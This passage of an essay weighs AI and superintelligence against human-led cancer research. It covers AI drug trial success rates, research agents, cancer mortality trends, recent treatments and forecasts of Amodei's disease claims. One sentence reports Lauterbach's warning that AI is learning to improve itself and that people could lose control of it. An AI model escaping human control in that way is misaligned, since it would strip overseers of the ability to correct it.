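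Most drugs fail however they are discovered, so individual failures like these don't show that AI is doing badly. To judge its performance, one has to compare the success rates of AI-discovered drugs with those of other drugs.

### Success rates by phase

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues made the best-known comparison in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). They counted the AI-discovered molecules that had completed each phase by the end of 2023. The table below adds 95% confidence intervals and two historical averages, one from Norstella for 2014 to 2023 and the other from the FDA's rough guide for the public.

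| Phase | AI-discovered molecules that passed | 95% interval | Norstella average | FDA guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% | 47% | 70% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | 28% | 33% |

AI-discovered molecules seem to do better in phase 1, but how much better depends on the average one picks. They clearly beat Norstella's 47%, while the FDA's 70% is within the margin of error. In phase 2 the sample is so small that they might be much better than other drugs or much worse. If later stages went as well as usual, the overall success rate would be

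0.88 × 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 18%,

compared with 6.7% for all drugs. But with the ends of the phase 2 interval in place of 0.40, the answer ranges from 5% to 33%.

There is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug, so researchers can change the success rates by including or leaving out a few molecules. Companies that use AI may also prefer well-understood targets, which would raise their success rate even if the AI added nothing. Bilodeau warns that the phase 1 advantage may not continue in later trials, which would make sense if AI designs safe molecules well but chooses targets no better than people do.

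### General models and research agents

Each of the systems so far does one job. Companies are also trying to get general models, such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, to propose hypotheses and run research as agents, planning and carrying out many steps with little supervision. This is closer to Amodei's virtual biologist.

In 2025 Google announced an "AI co-scientist", in which several copies of Gemini propose ideas, criticise them and rank them against each other. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested it by asking how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His team had spent years finding the answer, which is that the DNA uses tails from different viruses to get into new cells, but had not yet published it. Within two days the system ranked the same explanation first. However, the system had access to the team's earlier papers, which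 contained important clues. Penadés also gave it a well-chosen question, and finding the right question is often much of the work in research.

FutureHouse, the research organisation that Sam Rodriques runs, went further the same year with a system called Robin. It used Robin to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and proposed drugs to test. People did the experiments, and Robin analysed the results and suggested the next ones. Robin eventually selected ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The drug worked in cells in a dish, but that result doesn't show that it saves patients' sight.

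Anthropic made a bigger claim in September 2026, when it said that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions (Reuters). But a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times. If so, Claude may have noticed something important that the group had missed, or it may mostly have combined the group's own findings.

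The difference matters for the larger dispute because an AI that depends on unpublished human results speeds researchers up but can't get far ahead of them. Anyone making such a claim could help settle it by publishing everything the AI received and produced. A better test would be to ask the AI a question whose answer nobody knows yet, then check its answer with an experiment.

Anthropic has also started discovering drugs itself. According to Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, it has bought several biotech start-ups, including a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy, and has reportedly opened a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company therefore seems to agree with its critics that a model needs experiments of its own.

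### The Vertex test and Amodei's admission

A technology executive told Jeff Leiden of Vertex that AI would cure 90% of human disease within seven years. Leiden responded by describing Vertex's own experience with AI. Rawat reports in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases* that the company had roughly 50 AI companies comb through its data on 10,000 compounds, and none of them produced a working drug. "It just doesn't work by itself," Leiden said, according to Johnson in *Drug CEOs Balk at AI Hype on New Drugs*. Leiden's remark about the 50 companies comes from a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report by Xavier Martinez, which Mint republished as *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*.

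The figure of 50 failures out of 50 comes from an executive's summary rather than a published experiment. Its significance depends heavily on what Vertex asked for, how long the companies had and what Leiden counts as a working drug. If he means one that has succeeded in patients, a company that started in 2023 would almost certainly have failed by 2026 however good its AI was. The 10,000 compounds may also have included none that could become a good drug. Leiden considers AI useful as a scientist's "co-pilot", according to the Greek news site newmoney's *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;* So his evidence counts against AI working alone, as Amodei predicts it will, but not against the tools that drug companies already use.

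In the same report, Alex Devereson, who works on AI in drug development at the consultancy McKinsey, said that about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages come from "off-target" safety problems, in which a drug affects parts of the body it wasn't meant to. Current models struggle to predict these problems. More intelligence might help solve this, but only with data on how thousands of drugs affect the whole body.

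In August 2026, Amodei wrote that the most accurate complaint about AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and he called this "totally on us". Less than three months later, he told investors that several major diseases would be gone within a decade. The two statements are compatible, but nothing that happened between them gives much reason for more confidence. Kalinic reports that Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, replied that the prediction was "not likely" and that the slowest part would be getting proof from randomised trials in people.

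### What the record implies about superintelligence

People who expect much more from superintelligence can reply that today's AI isn't superintelligence. Transformer describes a hypothetical proponent who promises billions of superintelligences, equipped with armies of robots, that would design better experiments than people can and need fewer measurements.

The drugs' development dates strengthen this reply. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and rentosertib entered human trials before ChatGPT existed. The 2026 trial results are therefore evidence about AI from around 2020, and a drug designed by the best 2026 models probably won't have phase 2 results until around 2030. The same delay makes it hard to credit recent AI with recent successes. For example, people in Silicon Valley praised Moderna's cancer vaccine as an AI discovery, but its trials also began before ChatGPT.

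AlphaFold is evidence for both sides. It solved a problem that experts had worked on for half a century, which suggests that a superintelligence could solve others. But it learned from protein structures that people had spent decades measuring, rather than working out how proteins fold from the laws of physics. A smarter AI without those measurements would have had to collect many of them first.

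Phase 2 trial results could make this dispute less speculative before superintelligence arrives. If intelligence is the limiting factor, drugs from each new generation of AI should pass phase 2 more often, especially when the AI has chosen a new target. If the rate stays near 28% while AI gets much smarter, poor data and poor disease models are the more likely obstacle. Distinguishing between these explanations could take a few hundred results, and the current record of four successes out of ten is too small.

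### The case for specialised AI

Javorsky argues in her essay that AI does best when a problem has complete rules, a clear way to win, instant feedback and no physical constraints, as chess does. Medicine has none of these. Even where intelligence helps, she thinks specialised AI can supply much of it sooner and more cheaply than superintelligence could.

Ricks also favours specialised models, though his company could afford any kind. He told Fortune (2026) that biology doesn't follow the same rules as human language, so the future lies in building more models for "narrow prediction problems". He thinks people are still "like a toddler in the language of biology". This weakens the case for specialised AI a little, because people still have to decide which narrow problems matter, and they may choose badly if they understand so little of the biology.

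Javorsky's plan, *The Roadmap Forward*, has three parts. The first is to fund groups that already build AI tools for cancer, such as the Cancer AI Alliance, which lets researchers learn from patient records with identities removed. The second is to do more of what already looks promising in cancer care. This includes better access to screening and vaccines, a national database that links patients' genes, scans and treatments to their outcomes, and trials that test several drugs at once. It also includes work on CAR-T cells from donors, which Javorsky says could cut the price of a treatment from $500,000 to between $10,000 and $20,000.

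The third part lists ten obstacles that would hold back any AI, however good. Four of them concern data:

- Researchers don't know in enough detail what a healthy body looks like over time.
- They can't tell early enough whether a treatment is working.
- Cells and mice are poor guides to what will happen in people.
- Failed experiments often go unpublished, so AI learns from a flattering sample.

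For the last of these, the roadmap proposes requiring electronic laboratory notebooks in all US government-funded research. The other six obstacles concern money and institutions. For example, drug companies can earn more from treating a disease for years than from curing it once, and funders prefer safe projects to unusual ones. AI could make bad incentives worse. According to the roadmap, software that takes notes for doctors has already led to higher bills for the same care.

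The roadmap calls the second obstacle, finding early signs that a treatment works, the most valuable technical problem in medicine. It says that researchers would need to follow at least one full course of a disease to validate such a sign, but that a plausible one is better than nothing in the meantime. The mixed record of accelerated approval is a reason for caution, because acting on plausible signs could leave many people taking drugs that don't help them.

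Much of this plan would be worth doing whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. A national cancer database would help a superintelligence learn faster, and better trials would get its drugs to patients sooner. So a person could support nearly every item and still want superintelligence. The disagreement is about money and priorities. Javorsky says that biotech's share of investment is at a 20-year low while investors put large sums into superintelligence, and she thinks superintelligence is drawing funds away from biotech. That is plausible, but higher interest rates also hurt biotech companies, which often go a decade without any income.

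The plan's weakest point is politics, because many of its reforms need cooperation from governments, insurers, hospitals and drug companies that benefit from the current system. According to the roadmap, the American health system is in such trouble that radical change has become possible. If that is wrong, institutional reform might take at least as long as developing superintelligence.

Marcus agrees with Javorsky that better AI alone won't be enough to beat cancer. He repeats her example of tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was difficult to make and had little time left on its patent, so further investment was hard to justify, and no algorithm would have changed that. But Marcus thinks she underestimates how important the right algorithm is and how far away it remains. He thinks beating cancer will also take deeper forms of AI that can reason about chemistry, physics and biology, which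 today's systems do badly.

This puts him between the two camps. If he is right, funding today's specialised tools and fixing the institutions would help many patients but leave the hardest cancers unsolved until someone invents a new kind of AI, though he doesn't say it would have to be superintelligence. Until then he expects AI to help mostly with ordinary work, such as paperwork and finding patients for trials. Because the median trial takes more than 16 months to enrol its patients, that help could save more time than a faster way to design drugs.

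## How fast human-led cancer research is advancing

The cancer death rate in the United States peaked in 1991 and had fallen by 34% by 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's annual report, *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026). This rate is age-standardised: statisticians adjust it to a fixed mix of ages so that an ageing population doesn't hide progress. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of Americans who died of cancer rose by almost 5,000, but the adjusted rate fell by 1.5%.

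The other common measure is five-year relative survival, which is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis divided by the share of similar people in the general population who survive the same five years. The table shows both measures for a few cancers.

| Cancer | Survival, 1975–77 | Survival, 1995–97 | Survival, 2015–21 | Change in death rate per year, 2014–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
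| All cancers | 49% | 63% | 70% | −1.5% |
| Lung | 12% | 15% | 28% | −4.1% |
| Melanoma | 82% | 91% | 95% | −2.8% |
| Breast (women) | 75% | 87% | 92% | −1.2% |
| Prostate | 68% | 97% | 98% | −0.6% |
| Liver | 3% | 7% | 22% | 0.0% |
| Pancreas | 3% | 4% | 13% | +0.1% |
| Womb (uterine corpus) | 87% | 84% | 81% | +1.6% |

Five-year survival and death rates often lead to different conclusions about progress. Liver cancer patients are now three times as likely to survive five years as they were in the mid-1990s, but the death rate is nearly 50% higher, partly because more people get the disease. The death rate levelled off only in the past decade.

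### How earlier diagnosis inflates survival

Suppose a man will die of prostate cancer at 72 whatever his doctors do. If they diagnose it at 69, when he has symptoms, he does not count as a five-year survivor. If a blood test finds it at 65, he does, because he lives seven years after diagnosis, although he still dies at 72. Statisticians call the four years between the two diagnoses lead time.

Testing also finds tumours that would never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. If 50 out of 100 patients die within five years, five-year survival is 50%. If screening adds 50 people with harmless tumours, 100 out of 150 survive and five-year survival rises to 67%, even though the same 50 people die.

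Prostate cancer shows how large these effects can be. Survival rose from 68% to 97% between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, as blood tests for the disease became common. But the trends Siegel and colleagues report imply that the death rate was about a tenth higher in 1997 than in 1975. By 2023 it had fallen 53% from its 1993 peak, so testing and treatment probably saved many lives, though nobody could have worked out how many from the survival figures.

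Pancreatic cancer survival figures have a similar problem. Scans now detect more neuroendocrine tumours, a slow-growing type with a five-year survival rate of 72%, compared with 8% for the common type. Their share of cases rose from 4% in the mid-1990s to 10% now. If it had stayed at 4%, today's overall survival rate would be about four percentage points lower, which is almost half of the apparent improvement.

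Death rates are the better measure of progress, since finding a harmless tumour doesn't change them. But a drug that gives every patient an extra year before they die of cancer hardly changes the death rate in the long run, however much patients value that year.

### Less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment

Much of the fall in cancer deaths came from people quitting smoking or never starting. The share of American adults who smoke dropped from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023, and the lung cancer death rate among men has fallen 62% since 1990. The National Cancer Institute's *Annual Report to the Nation* (2025) attributes most of the recent progress to declines in lung cancer and other cancers linked to smoking.

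In a 2024 modelling study, Katrina Goddard of the National Cancer Institute and her colleagues estimated that prevention, screening and treatment averted 5.9 million American deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. Less smoking accounted for well over half of these. Prevention and screening together accounted for about 80%, and better treatment for the other 20%. Treatment's share is probably higher for cancer as a whole, because the study didn't include leukaemia, myeloma or melanoma, where new drugs have been especially effective.

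The share of averted deaths due to treatment also differs between cancers. Siegel and colleagues cite research attributing three quarters of the fall in breast cancer deaths to treatment and the rest to screening. That would mean treatment has prevented about 410,000 of the 546,000 breast cancer deaths averted since 1989.

Comparing new cases with deaths gives a rough idea of how fast progress against lung cancer has been. Over the past decade, new cases among women fell by 1.3% a year and deaths by 3.5%. The gap of about two percentage points must come mostly from earlier detection and better treatment. Treatment probably contributed more, because only 18% of the people eligible for lung screening had a scan in 2022.

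### Whether more knowledge has reduced deaths

If the US cancer death rate had stayed at its peak, 4.8 million more Americans would have died of cancer by 2023. Javorsky's claim that the explosion of medical knowledge "has not significantly moved the needle on cancer mortality" is therefore wrong if taken literally.

A weaker version of her claim is harder to dismiss. The overall death rate has fallen by a steady 1.5% a year since 2001, while by the estimates she uses, medical knowledge was doubling faster and faster. If knowledge reduced deaths in any simple way, the decline should have sped up.

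Part of the answer is that the average has been steady while progress against individual cancers has changed a lot. The yearly fall in lung cancer deaths grew from 1% around 2000 to over 4% in the past decade, while progress against prostate cancer slowed from 3.5% a year to 0.6%. Smoking also complicates Javorsky's argument. The discovery in the 1950s that cigarettes cause lung cancer was one of the most valuable findings in cancer research, so knowledge did save lives. But governments and smokers took decades to act on it, which is the kind of delay she thinks intelligence can't fix. Smoking will still cause about 183,000 cancer deaths in the United States in 2026, or 29% of the total, and preventing them doesn't require any new discovery.

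Five-year survival for oesophageal cancer, Javorsky's own example, has more than quadrupled since the mid-1970s. It was 5% then, 13% in the mid-1990s, and 20% when she first looked it up. Fourteen years later, she found it had risen to only 21.9%. That latest figure covers people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, so it reflects little of the effect of newer drugs. Brain cancer would have supported her argument better, because survival was 32% in the mid-1990s and is 33% now.

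### Treatments that changed outcomes

Imatinib is the classic example of a drug that came from understanding a cancer's cause. In 1960 two scientists in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally small chromosome in the cells of patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Others later showed that two chromosomes had swapped pieces, joining two genes into one. The joined gene makes a protein called BCR-ABL, which constantly signals the cell to divide. Imatinib switches the protein off by blocking the pocket where it binds its fuel, ATP.

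In a trial of 1,106 newly diagnosed patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia, the abnormal chromosome became undetectable within 18 months in 76% of those taking imatinib, compared with 15% of those on the older treatment. Five-year survival has risen from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70%, and Siegel and colleagues say most patients now have a near-normal life expectancy. For many, the pills control the leukaemia long term without curing it, and it often returns if they stop taking them. The disease is unusual in depending so heavily on one faulty protein, and it makes up less than 0.5% of new cancer cases.

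Checkpoint inhibitors are antibodies that work on the immune system instead of the tumour. T cells, which kill infected and abnormal cells, carry proteins that act as brakes and stop them from attacking healthy tissue. Many tumours survive by activating one of these proteins, called PD-1. Checkpoint inhibitors block these proteins so that the T cells can attack the tumour. The main danger is that the T cells can also attack healthy organs.

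Before 2011, half of patients with advanced melanoma typically died within about a year. In a trial of 945 such patients, 43% of those who received two checkpoint inhibitors together were still alive after ten years. The effect is also visible in national statistics, with the melanoma death rate falling by nearly 6% a year from 2013 to 2017 after two decades of little change.

CAR-T therapy goes a step further by giving T cells a new gene for a receptor that recognises a protein on the cancer cells, usually CD19 in leukaemia. In the trial that led to the first approval, most of the children and young adults went into remission, but after three years only 44% of the treated patients were alive without a relapse. A later CAR-T therapy for myeloma kept a third of 97 patients free of progression for at least five years after a single infusion, although nearly all had run out of standard options.

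CAR-T therapy works much less well against solid tumours. The treatment also destroys healthy B cells, a type of immune cell, because they carry CD19 too, but patients can live without them. It is hard to find a target on a lung or bowel tumour that doesn't also appear on an organ the patient needs.

### Drugs against RAS

RAS proteins are switches that tell a cell when to grow, and mutations can jam them in the "on" position. Scientists discovered such mutations in human tumours in 1982, but for decades they couldn't make a drug that worked, because the proteins are smooth and have few pockets for a molecule to fit into. The first RAS drug was approved in 2021, but it blocked only one mutation, which is fairly common in lung cancer but rare in pancreatic cancer.

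Daraxonrasib blocks many forms of RAS. It acts as a "molecular glue", according to the Greek news site Dnews' *Σημαντική εξέλιξη στον καρκίνο του παγκρέατος*. The drug attaches to cyclophilin A, a common protein in cells, and the pair sticks to active RAS and stops it from signaling. This matters most for pancreatic cancer, since mutations in KRAS, one of the RAS genes, drive over 90% of cases, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Pancreatic Cancer* (2026).

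The main trial randomly assigned 500 patients whose pancreatic cancer had spread, and who had already had one round of chemotherapy, to daraxonrasib or more chemotherapy. Half of those on the drug lived for at least 13.2 months, compared with 6.7 months on chemotherapy. The hazard ratio for death was 0.40. The FDA approved the drug in August 2026 for patients who have had earlier treatment or can't tolerate combination chemotherapy, according to OncLive's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (2026).

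This is a remarkable result for such a deadly disease, but it isn't close to a cure. Tumours shrank substantially in only 32% of patients, and half died within about 13 months. Drugs often do more good when given earlier, and *Daraxonrasib’s Expanding Reach Signals a New Phase of RAS Inhibition* (Wahner, 2026) reports that developers are now turning to earlier treatment, other tumours and drug combinations.

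All of these treatments took a long time to arrive:

| Treatment | Early discovery | First approval | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imatinib | Abnormal chromosome, 1960 | 2001 | 41 |
| RAS drugs | RAS mutations in human tumours, 1982 | 2021 | 39 |
| CAR-T therapy | First T cells with artificial receptors, 1989 | 2017 | 28 |
| Checkpoint inhibitors | Releasing a brake shrinks tumours in mice, 1996 | 2011 | 15 |

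The starting dates are partly a matter of choice, but trials took up only a fraction of most of these periods. For RAS, chemists knew the target and had good reason to pursue it, but they lacked a way to make a drug bind tightly to it. This supports the view that more intelligence would help, although better tools for studying proteins also helped solve the problem.

### The personalised melanoma vaccine

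Intismeran autogene, a vaccine from Moderna and Merck, trains the immune system to fight a cancer the patient already has. After surgeons remove a patient's melanoma, a laboratory compares the tumour's DNA with the patient's healthy DNA to find the tumour's mutations. These mutations produce abnormal proteins called neoantigens, which T cells can recognise. The companies choose up to 34 neoantigens and make a strand of mRNA that carries the instructions for all of them. The patient's cells use these instructions to produce the neoantigens, and T cells learn to attack any remaining cancer cells that carry them.

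The phase 3 trial enrolled 1,137 patients whose melanoma surgeons had completely removed but who had a high risk of relapse. Everyone received pembrolizumab, a checkpoint inhibitor that Merck sells as Keytruda. Two thirds also received intismeran, and the rest received a placebo. HealthDay's *ESMO* (2026) and Europa Press' *Una vacuna personalizada contra el melanoma combinada con inmunoterapia reduce el riesgo* (2026) give the results after a median of about two years:

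| Outcome | With intismeran | With placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive without recurrence at two years | 82.2% | 70.0% | 0.58 |
| Alive without distant spread at two years | 88.5% | 80.2% | 0.62 |
| Severe side effects | 23.6% | 20.3% | – |

In other words, out of 100 patients like these, about 70 would be free of cancer after two years even without the vaccine, another 12 would be because of it, and 18 would relapse or die despite it. EconoTimes' *INTerpath-001 Results Show 42% Lower Risk of Melanoma Recurrence or Death* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.75 for the first hazard ratio, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also impressive because earlier phase 3 trials that added a second checkpoint inhibitor after surgery had failed to improve on using one alone.

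Nobody knows yet whether the vaccine helps people live longer. Overall survival didn't differ significantly between the groups, but it was too early to expect a clear answer. In an encouraging result from a smaller trial of 157 patients, the risk of recurrence or death was still 49% lower with the vaccine after five years, according to Fierce Biotech's *Merck-Moderna cancer vaccine sustains 49% melanoma risk reduction at 5 years* (2026).

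The vaccine may not work as well against other cancers. Melanoma is particularly easy for the immune system to recognise, as the Spanish researcher Luis Álvarez-Vallina pointed out in MercoPress' *A personalized mRNA therapy passes a phase 3 melanoma trial* (2026). Financial analysts at RBC also questioned the vaccine's value for money in BioSpace's *ESMO 2026* (2026), arguing that giving patients immunotherapy before surgery works about as well and could cost much less. The companies are testing the vaccine against lung, bladder and kidney cancer, and expect to start selling it for melanoma in 2027, according to KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%*.

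AI deserves credit for only part of the work on intismeran. A melanoma can have hundreds of mutations, and most are useless for a vaccine because the patient's cells won't display them or T cells won't respond to them. Software uses machine learning to help predict which 34 are the best targets. Jane Healy, who leads early cancer drug development at Merck, told BioSpace that AI and machine learning were among the advances that made the vaccine possible.

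But people came up with the main ideas long before today's AI. Moderna and Merck agreed to develop personalised cancer vaccines together in 2016, and the first patient received a dose in 2017. Transformer dates the first trial to September 2022, which must be too late, because patients in the second trial had already been followed for more than five years by mid-2026. Transformer is right, though, that machine learning of this kind is routine in biomedical research, and that calling the vaccine an AI discovery is "a huge stretch".

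The trial also can't show how much the software contributed, because no group received a vaccine with neoantigens picked at random or by a simple rule. Intismeran is best described as a product of human-led research that used specialised AI for one important step.

### How long a 90% fall would take

If the death rate falls by a constant fraction r each year, then after t years it will be

death rate = today's death rate × e^(−rt).

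A 90% fall means that e^(−rt) = 0.1, so

t = ln(10) / r ≈ 2.303 / r.

At 1.5% a year, this takes about 154 years, until around 2177. The answer is very sensitive to r:

| Trend | Yearly fall | Years to a 90% fall |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers since 2001 | 1.5% | 154 |
| All cancers, 2015–2019 | 2.1% | 110 |
| Lung cancer since 2013 | 4.1% | 56 |
| Breast cancer since 2010 | 1.2% | 192 |
| Prostate cancer since 2012 | 0.6% | 384 |

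The 2.1% comes from an earlier official estimate reported in AuntMinnie's *NCI reports downward trend in U.S. cancer deaths*. Amodei's figure of about 2% a year is close to it, but the longer-term decline is slower, at 1.5% a year. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 68% over 75 years, rather than the 78% his figure implies.

There are good reasons to expect slower progress than the formula predicts. Much of the recent fall in cancer death rates came from people smoking less, and with 11% of adults still smoking, there is less left to gain from further reductions. Cancers linked to obesity are becoming more common, according to the American Hospital Association's *Report finds steady decline in cancer death rates*, and advances in treatment may keep getting more expensive as research productivity falls.

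The average also includes pancreatic and liver cancer, which together cause 13% of US cancer deaths and whose death rates changed little between 2014 and 2023. If both rates stayed flat, the overall rate couldn't fall by 90% even if every other cancer disappeared. A 90% fall therefore requires breakthroughs against the worst cancers, not just more of what has worked for lung and breast cancer.

However, the data end in 2023, before daraxonrasib or intismeran could have had any effect. Doctors first give many drugs to patients who are close to death, and only later to patients they might still cure. Progress can also come in sudden jumps, as it did for melanoma, but a jump in one disease makes little difference to total cancer deaths. Melanoma causes only 1.4% of US cancer deaths, so a vaccine that prevented all of them would reduce cancer deaths by about as much as one ordinary year of progress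 against all cancers.

### Cervical cancer and its target dates

Cervical cancer is the main exception to this slow, uncertain progress, because health authorities have set dates for eliminating it as a public health problem. The World Health Organization defines elimination as fewer than four new cases a year per 100,000 women. By 2030, it has asked every country to vaccinate 90% of girls by the age of 15, screen 70% of women by 35 and again by 45, and treat 90% of those who have the disease or its early signs. Australia hopes to eliminate cervical cancer by 2035 and England by 2040.

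These dates are realistic because the vaccine works so well against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cases of cervical cancer. The vaccine contains shells of the virus without its genetic material, so it can't cause an infection. The body responds by making antibodies that block the real virus before it can enter cells. Cervical cancer also takes years to develop, which gives doctors time to find and remove abnormal cells.

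Among 1.7 million girls and women followed in Sweden, those vaccinated against HPV before age 17 had 88% less cervical cancer than those who were unvaccinated. In England, rates fell by 87% among women offered the vaccine at 12 or 13.

Recent national trends barely show this. The US death rate from cervical cancer has fallen by only 0.7% a year since 2003, and five-year survival dropped from 73% in the mid-1990s to 68%. Survival may have fallen partly because screening prevents many of the slower-growing cancers, so those that remain are harder to treat. Deaths are falling slowly because few women at the ages when cervical cancer deaths are most common have had the vaccine. As vaccinated women reach those ages, deaths should fall much faster, even without any further discovery.

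Elimination in this sense still leaves some cases. A country with 30 million women and a rate just below the threshold would have nearly 1,200 new patients a year. Progress also depends on getting vaccination and screening to women. Siegel and colleagues found that women in Mississippi get cervical cancer more than twice as often as women in Massachusetts, although both states have the same vaccine and tests.

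## Whether superintelligence or human researchers would reach cures first

Superintelligence would reach a cure first if

arrival date + lag < human date,

where the lag is the time from the arrival of superintelligence to the cure, and the human date is when human-led research would find the same cure without it. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2035 and needs ten years to cure some cancer. It gets there first if people would otherwise have needed until 2050, but not if they would have managed by 2042.

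Nobody knows any of these numbers, so each is best given as a range of possible values, some more likely than others. The date when human researchers would reach a cure also depends on which cancer is meant and what counts as a cure. It may be less than 15 years away for eliminating cervical cancer in England, and more than a century away for cutting all cancer deaths by 90%.

### When superintelligence might arrive

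Few forecasts are about superintelligence itself. Most are about AGI or automated programming, and superintelligence could come months or decades after either.

In July 2026, the typical forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, one system has to pass several tests, including a conversation test, school-level mathematics and an old video game. The tests for the later milestone are harder and include assembling a model car. An AI could pass all of these tests without being able to run a cancer laboratory.

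The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 used a stricter definition, requiring AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But the institute found that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating AI progress on benchmarks, so these dates may be too late.

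The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses mainly on when AI will automate coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, AI would take about two and a half years to go from tasks that take a person two working days to those that take a working year. But testing code can take seconds, while a biologist may wait months for a result. Progress in coding is therefore better evidence about when superintelligence will arrive than about how quickly it would cure diseases.

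Amodei expects powerful AI much earlier than the experts do. In January 2025 he guessed that AI would be better than all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025). In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he still thought "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for powerful AI, was just a few years away.

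### What Amodei told investors in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic released a video for potential investors in which Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade", or before November 2036.

Amodei's 2024 essay had no such deadline. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay's five to ten years began only once powerful AI existed. The essay also had a different aim for each disease, whereas in the video he used the same phrase for all four. In the essay, he wrote that some rare cancers might persist and that Alzheimer's would be easier to prevent than to reverse, because existing brain damage is hard to undo.

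Anthropic's CEO had been getting bolder for some time. At Davos in January 2025, he made the forecast conditional on getting AI right. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* reports that in August 2026 he wrote that curing most human disease in about five to ten years would "actually be possible", however crazy it sounded to biologists. Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026) reports that he made much the same forecast in September, on the condition that researchers could apply AI at every stage of developing a treatment. In November he attached the condition "if we do this right" to an "age of miracles", but not to what he said about the four diseases.

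The 2024 estimate is still consistent with the 2036 deadline, but only barely. If the lag is five years, powerful AI has to arrive by November 2031. If it is seven and a half, AI has to arrive by spring 2029, and if it is ten, AI has to be here already. In July 2026, Amodei told the medical news outlet STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress each year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. By his measure, then, the five to ten years hadn't started. If powerful AI arrived on the later Metaculus date, October 2032, even a five-year lag would miss the deadline by about a year.

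Amodei also had a financial reason to sound confident. Financial Express reports that Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. Its prospectus was more cautious and said AI could bring cures "within reach". Rami Elghandour, a biotech executive, called Amodei's statements "insane things to say in an IPO pitch", according to Kalinic. None of this makes the forecast false. But The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* reports that he had written in August that most people find the promise of an AI cancer cure deceptive, so he knew the claim would sound deceptive without its conditions.

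### Why doctors and drug developers disagree

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister who trained as a doctor, accepts that AI can help treat cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness but objects to the idea of curing them all in ten years, according to Guzmán in *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción*. He added that it was unclear whether people like Amodei know so little about medicine or are deliberately misleading the public.

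Lauterbach isn't generally sceptical of AI, though. In September 2026, after visiting OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, he warned in an interview with Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger that AI is learning to improve itself and that people could lose control of it. In January 2025, according to ExtremNews' *Lauterbach*, he said that AI, digital records and research data would make cancer and dementia mostly curable, or at least uncommon, in 20 to 30 years. That would be between 2045 and 2055, so he and Amodei agree that this can happen but differ by roughly 10 to 20 years about when. Other experts thought Lauterbach's forecast was too confident as well.

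TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reports that other medical experts rule out a complete cure within ten years because trials take so long. NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* attributes a similar objection to pharmaceutical leaders and puts total development time at 10 to 12 years. At that pace, a drug started the day the video came out would reach patients between 2036 and 2038. To meet Amodei's deadline, the cures would have to be in development already, or AI would have to shorten the trials. Amodei expects AI to shorten them because very effective drugs need smaller trials, but this helps least with diseases that progress slowly. Testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's, for example, means treating healthy people and waiting to see who falls ill.

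Other objections concern the biology. The computational chemist Rich Law replied to Amodei that the data exists for less than 1% of biology, according to Kalinic. The figure is presumably rhetorical, but the data is scarce. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, argues that cancer is more than one disease and will take more than a decade to eradicate, and calls the promise about mental illness "absolute fantasy". He and the cardiologist Eric Topol point out that current AI lacks a deep understanding of biological causes, according to NDTV. The objection about current AI is weaker because Amodei's forecast relies on AI that doesn't exist yet.

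According to Mint, Jeff Leiden was responding to an unnamed technology leader's claim that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years when he said "complete BS", though some news reports include the remark among the replies to the video.

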